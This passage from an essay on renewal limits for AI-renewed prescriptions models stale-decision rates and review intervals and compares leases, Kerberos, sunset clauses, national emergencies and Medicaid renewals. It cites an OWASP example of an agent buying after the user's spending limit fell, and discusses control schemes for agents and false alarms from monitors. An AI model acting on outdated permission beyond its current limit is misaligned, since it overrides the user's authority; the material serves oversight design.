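As in the earlier model of stale decisions, assume that a premise the AI cannot see has a 2% chance of becoming false in each cycle. By the last permitted renewal, on day 270, three cycles have passed and the share of stale decisions is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. It reaches 7.8% just before the fresh decision. If the physician catches every stale case, the share returns to zero and the pattern repeats. With no renewal limit, the stale share would be 21.5% after 12 consecutive renewals.

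This requires a physician to make a fresh decision in one cycle out of four, or about 1,000 decisions a year for 1,000 patients, compared with 4,000 if a physician judged every renewal. Each yearly review is also more likely to turn up a stale prescription. About 78 of the 1,000 prescriptions are stale by day 360, whereas a physician who looked every 90 days would find about 20 each time. Since people miss rare errors more often than common ones, a physician deciding yearly may catch a larger share of the stale prescriptions.

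No physician will catch every stale case, however. Suppose the fresh decision catches a share *d* of them and replaces those prescriptions with suitable ones. If *x* is the stale share just before one fresh decision, then (1 − d)x remains stale afterward. Four cycles later the share is

x′ = 1 − 0.98⁴ × (1 − (1 − d)x)

It stops changing when x′ equals x, which happens at

x = (1 − 0.98⁴) / (1 − 0.98⁴(1 − d))

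The table gives the stale share one cycle earlier, at the last renewal the AI may make.

| Share of stale cases that the fresh decision catches | Last AI renewal of the third year (day 990) | Last AI renewal of the year, long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 75% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 25% | 15.2% | 23.7% |
| 0% | 19.9% | towards 100% |

A catch rate of 25% is realistic for ordinary care, since GPs in the Italian trial described earlier stopped 24% of the drugs that experts had judged inappropriate. At a 25% catch rate, the renewal limit lowers the stale share in the third year only from about 20% to 15%.

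An organization could respond by requiring fresh decisions more often or by improving them. With a 25% catch rate, the long-run stale share just before a fresh decision is about 25%. Doubling the catch rate lowers it to 14.4%. Making fresh decisions twice as often lowers it to 14.2% but takes twice as many appointments. More frequent decisions also help less if physicians miss the same kinds of case each time. Giving physicians better information is therefore probably the better option, especially if it comes from an examination or blood test that the AI could not obtain.

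### How long to wait for a fresh decision

The right interval depends on how much harm a stale decision does. Let *c* be the cost of a fresh decision, *λ* the daily chance that a premise fails, *h* the harm per day while a stale decision continues, and *T* the number of days between fresh decisions. A premise that fails at a random moment goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, so the total cost per day is roughly

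c/T + λhT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/(λh)).

A fresh decision might cost about $40, close to the list price of Doctronic's video visits. If premises fail at a rate of 2% per 90 days and a stale prescription does about $2.80 of harm a day, the best interval between fresh decisions is 360 days. If the harm is 16 times as great, about $44 a day, the best interval is 90 days, and the AI should not renew the drug at all.

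Putting a dollar value on harm is crude, but it is a useful guide that the frequency of fresh decisions should rise with the square root of the harm. If a stale prescription for one drug is four times as harmful as for another, fresh decisions should come twice as often. This favors setting a separate limit for each drug, as Utah's proposed visit rules do, over one limit for the whole list.

### Time-limited permissions in computing

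Engineers put time limits on permissions partly because a computer that has crashed cannot return a permission. In 1989 the computer scientists Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed the *lease*, under which a server lets another machine rely on its copy of a file for a fixed term. If that machine stops responding, the server only has to wait for the term to end. Short leases reduce the wait but require more renewal messages.

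Kerberos, a login system used in many office networks, has something very close to a renewal limit. After a user enters a password, Kerberos issues a "ticket" that gives access to files and other services. Under Microsoft's default settings, a ticket lasts ten hours, and software can keep renewing it for up to seven days without involving the user. After that, the user has to log in again. If the software stops renewing the ticket before then, access ends within ten hours.

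A permission can also become wrong before its term ends. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* cites an example from OWASP, a software security organization, in which an agent gets permission for a purchase, the user's spending limit falls, and the agent buys anyway. OWASP recommends permissions that cover one task for a short time, and a new check before each action. The short term limits how long the agent can use an outdated permission, but only the new check can prevent this purchase.

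### Authority that follows current evidence

A 90-day term is a guess about how long a decision will stay right. The same paper proposes tying an agent's authority to current evidence as well as to a person's original grant. It works in five steps:

1. A person sets a ceiling on what the agent may do.
2. The system checks which evidence is still valid and applies to present conditions.
3. It works out which claims about the agent's safety that evidence supports.
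4. A policy written by people turns those claims into a current limit, which can never exceed the ceiling.
5. Whenever the limit changes, a version number goes up, and the system rejects any action approved under an older number.

For a prescription, the physician might let the AI renew for up to 90 days at a time. The AI could use all 90 if the latest blood test was less than six months old, but only 30 if the test was older, and it would have to escalate if there was no test. The 30-day renewal would give the physician time to arrange a new test without leaving the patient short of medicine. A new result would restore the full 90 days.

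So far the approach has been tested only in a simulated trading program. The user's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed $10,000 in normal markets. When the market moved into conditions that the agent's earlier evaluation did not cover, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders. The agent regained its authority when the market returned to normal. In another test, the system stopped an order approved before such a change from reaching the simulated broker. Changing the dashboard's color theme had no effect, as intended.

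These results show that the software follows its design. The paper's sole author built the system and wrote its 48 scenario tests, and did not compare it with simpler methods such as short-lived permissions. The tests also fed each change straight into the system. In real use, the agent would keep the same authority after a change that nobody observed, so this approach would not have helped the patient whose knee healed unless the news reached the AI. A renewal limit is still a useful backstop because it takes effect even when no new evidence arrives.

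People also still have to decide how much evidence is enough. In one test of two policies on identical facts, the cautious one cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

An attacker or a faulty monitor could also keep reducing an agent's authority by raising false alarms. The paper suggests requiring confirmation of doubtful evidence and a waiting period before authority returns. Repeated false alarms could leave patients with a series of short supplies and unnecessary appointments.

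### Sunset clauses

Legislatures also set expiry dates, using *sunset clauses* that end a law or a public agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Texas has applied these to many of its state agencies since 1977, usually on a 12-year cycle. A commission with its own staff studies each agency before the legislature votes. The state has abolished about 40 agencies outright.

The deadline can also become a bargaining tool. In 2017 the Texas legislature adjourned without renewing the board that licenses physicians, after a dispute over other bills, and the governor had to call a special session to keep the board in existence.

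The USA PATRIOT Act shows how much the effect of an expiry date depends on what legislators know when it arrives. In 2001 Congress put an end date on 16 of the act's surveillance provisions, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times, including the one the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection in 2013. When the two provisions next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress renewed them but ended the bulk collection. Both provisions lapsed in 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension. Congress had mostly extended the provisions routinely until legislators had new information and enough of them were willing to let the power lapse.

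### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 grew out of the discovery that nobody had ended several old national emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the Senate set up a committee in the early 1970s to study ending the one national emergency it knew of, which dated from 1950. The committee found four in force, including one about a postal strike.

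Congress responded with an expiry date and a regular review. Under the U.S. Code, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it. Every six months, each house of Congress also "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency.

Presidents have found the first requirement easy to meet. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). There may still be a reason for the emergency, because the renewal notices cite 1981 agreements with Iran that the parties have not finished carrying out. But that would be a new reason, and under the test for renewals, a new reason calls for a new decision.

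About 40 national emergencies were in force in January 2025, according to Little. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a later count of at least 48. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which runs to June 2026, supports a similar total.

Some renewals involve little visible reconsideration. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) notes that President Trump extended an emergency over energy supplies in January 2026 without adding an explanation. That month, a single notice continued the emergencies over the southern border and over drug cartels. The Brennan Center lists an Iraq emergency that Trump renewed in May 2026, although a 2014 order had ended its substantive provisions. It also notes that one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came late. The late notice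 continued the emergency anyway.

Annual expiry does remove emergencies that presidents no longer want, but it does little to test the ones they find useful. Of the first 30 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list, declared between 1979 and January 2001, only six were in force in June 2026, although presidents had replaced several of the others with new ones on the same subject. The 2009 swine flu emergency appears to have ended because nobody renewed it.

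Congress was supposed to provide that test, and it rarely has. The 1979 Iran emergency has passed more than 90 six-month review points. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee reviewed it twice in 1980, but found no public record after that of Congress discussing an end to any emergency until 2005. By February 2025, members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies. Congress had taken some action on 13 of them and enacted one, which ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. In practice, Congress treats the six-month review as an opportunity to vote, and an emergency continues if it doesn't.

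A resolution can matter without becoming law. In 2005 Representative George Miller used the procedure against an emergency proclamation that let government contractors pay lower wages after Hurricane Katrina, according to KQED's *If Trump Declares an Emergency to Build the Wall*. President George W. Bush revoked the proclamation eight weeks after issuing it.

Ending an emergency against a president's wishes is much harder than Congress intended when it passed the act. Originally, simple majorities in both houses could end one without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled that kind of procedure unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. Majorities in both houses voted to end Trump's border emergency in 2019, but they could not override his veto.

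The act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution and the full House three more to vote, as Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explains. In 2025 House Republicans adopted a rule that the coming days would not count as calendar days for this purpose, so the deadline never arrived. They passed similar rules in April and September, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026).

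In February 2026, House leaders tried to block until 31 July any floor votes to end tariffs, but lost by 214 to 217, as Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) reports. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. PBS's *House rebukes Trump's tariffs on Canada, passes SAVE Act* (2026) described the vote as largely symbolic. Later that month the Supreme Court struck down Trump's use of emergency powers to impose global tariffs.

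The block on votes ended because continuing it required a majority vote. The emergencies continue because a president can renew them alone and opponents need two-thirds of Congress to stop them. Bills in Congress would reverse this by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A renewal limit for AI should work the same way, so that a treatment continues past the limit only if a physician decides it should. If the physician only had a chance to object, many chains would probably continue, as the emergencies do. The drawback is that people can lose something they need when nobody acts in time.

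### What happens when people lose coverage by default

Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes, shows how large that harm can be. States have generally renewed coverage once a year. They first try to renew it automatically using data they already have, such as wage records, and send a form if the data don't confirm that someone still qualifies. People who don't return the form can lose coverage even if they are still eligible.

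The pandemic tested both defaults. From March 2020 to March 2023, states received extra federal money on condition that they kept almost everyone enrolled, so outdated enrollments built up. In 2022 the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that about 15 million people would lose coverage when the rule ended, including 8.2 million who would no longer qualify and 6.8 million who would still be eligible.

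States then had to review everyone in little more than a year. By September 2024 they had removed more than 25 million people, according to KFF, a health policy research organization. They removed 69% of them for procedural reasons, such as a missing form. Some of those people had probably ignored the form because they had moved or had insurance through a new job. But many still needed Medicaid. When KFF surveyed adults who had lost it, 47% had since re-enrolled and 23% were uninsured.

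Some of the losses came from errors in the automatic renewals. In about 30 states, the systems checked whether a whole household qualified when they should have checked each person, which in the decision record would be a wrong entry under "for whom". Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so the data might confirm a child's eligibility but not a parent's. The systems then required a form for the whole family, and if nobody returned it, the child lost coverage too. In August 2023, federal officials told states to fix the problem, and the next month they announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage.

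More frequent checks can increase this kind of loss. If each renewal wrongly ends coverage for 5% of eligible people, about 10% lose coverage in a year with six-monthly renewals, compared with 5% with yearly renewals. A 2025 law requires states to check eligibility every six months for most adults who gained coverage through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, starting with renewals due on or after 31 December 2026.

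Adding a renewal limit to prescriptions that an AI already renews could cause a similar rush of reviews. The first fresh decisions will all reach physicians at once unless the company spreads them over the year.

### When a missed renewal should end the decision

People who lose Medicaid coverage don't have to apply again if they return the renewal form within 90 days. For a medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly, help after the lapse may come too late. The alternative is to continue the decision for a few days while a person reviews it.

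Let *p* be the chance that the decision is stale, *L* the harm of interrupting a decision that is still right, and *h* the harm per day of continuing one that isn't. Continuing for *t* days does less expected harm than a lapse if

p × h × t < (1 − p) × L

The longest continuation worth allowing is therefore t = (1 − p)L / (ph).

The value of *p* depends on why the renewal did not happen. If the AI's servers were down, the patient's prescription is no more likely than usual to be stale, so *p* might be the 6% from the worked example. If the patient did not answer the AI's questions, they may have stopped taking the drug. Suppose 50% of patients with stale prescriptions fail to answer, compared with 5% of those with valid ones. Then

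p = (0.06 × 0.5) / (0.06 × 0.5 + 0.94 × 0.05) ≈ 39%

The next table uses illustrative figures to compare a beta blocker with the elevator mechanic's building pass. It assumes that stopping the beta blocker suddenly does as much harm as taking unneeded tablets for 50 days, and that interrupting a valid pass does as much harm as leaving an unneeded one active for half a day.

| Why the renewal did not happen | Chance the decision is stale | Longest continuation, beta blocker | Longest continuation, building pass |
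|---|---|---|---|
| The system was offline | 6% | 783 days | 8 days |
| Nobody answered | 39% | 78 days | Less than 1 day |

Nobody should give a patient 783 days of tablets because a server failed. Given that figure, stopping the drug because of the failure would almost certainly be a mistake, and a physician has ample time to look at the case. The pass should end at once if the mechanic does not reply, but a grace period of about a week makes sense after a technical fault.

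A temporary continuation needs its own limits, or it becomes another way to renew without a decision. The person who made the original decision should authorize it in advance and set its last day. The AI should be able to use it only once before a person makes a fresh decision, and must send the case to a named person on the first day so that someone uses the extra time to decide.

If that person still hasn't acted by the last day, the building pass can lapse. The beta blocker is harder to let lapse, because physicians usually lower the dose gradually before stopping it, and an AI with continuation-only authority cannot change a dose. The case should then go to an on-call clinician, who can either continue the drug or plan how to stop it safely.

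When a decision restricts someone, ending it too early and continuing it too long harm different parties. A bank may lose money if its freeze on an account lapses too early, while the customer may be unable to pay rent if the freeze continues without good reason. The formula adds these harms, so a large enough risk to the bank could justify a long freeze on an innocent customer's account. Most restrictions should therefore lapse unless the organization that wants them renews them. A brief continuation is reasonable when even a short gap could do irreversible damage, such as letting stolen money leave the country, but the bank should tell the customer and have only a few days to decide whether to renew the freeze.
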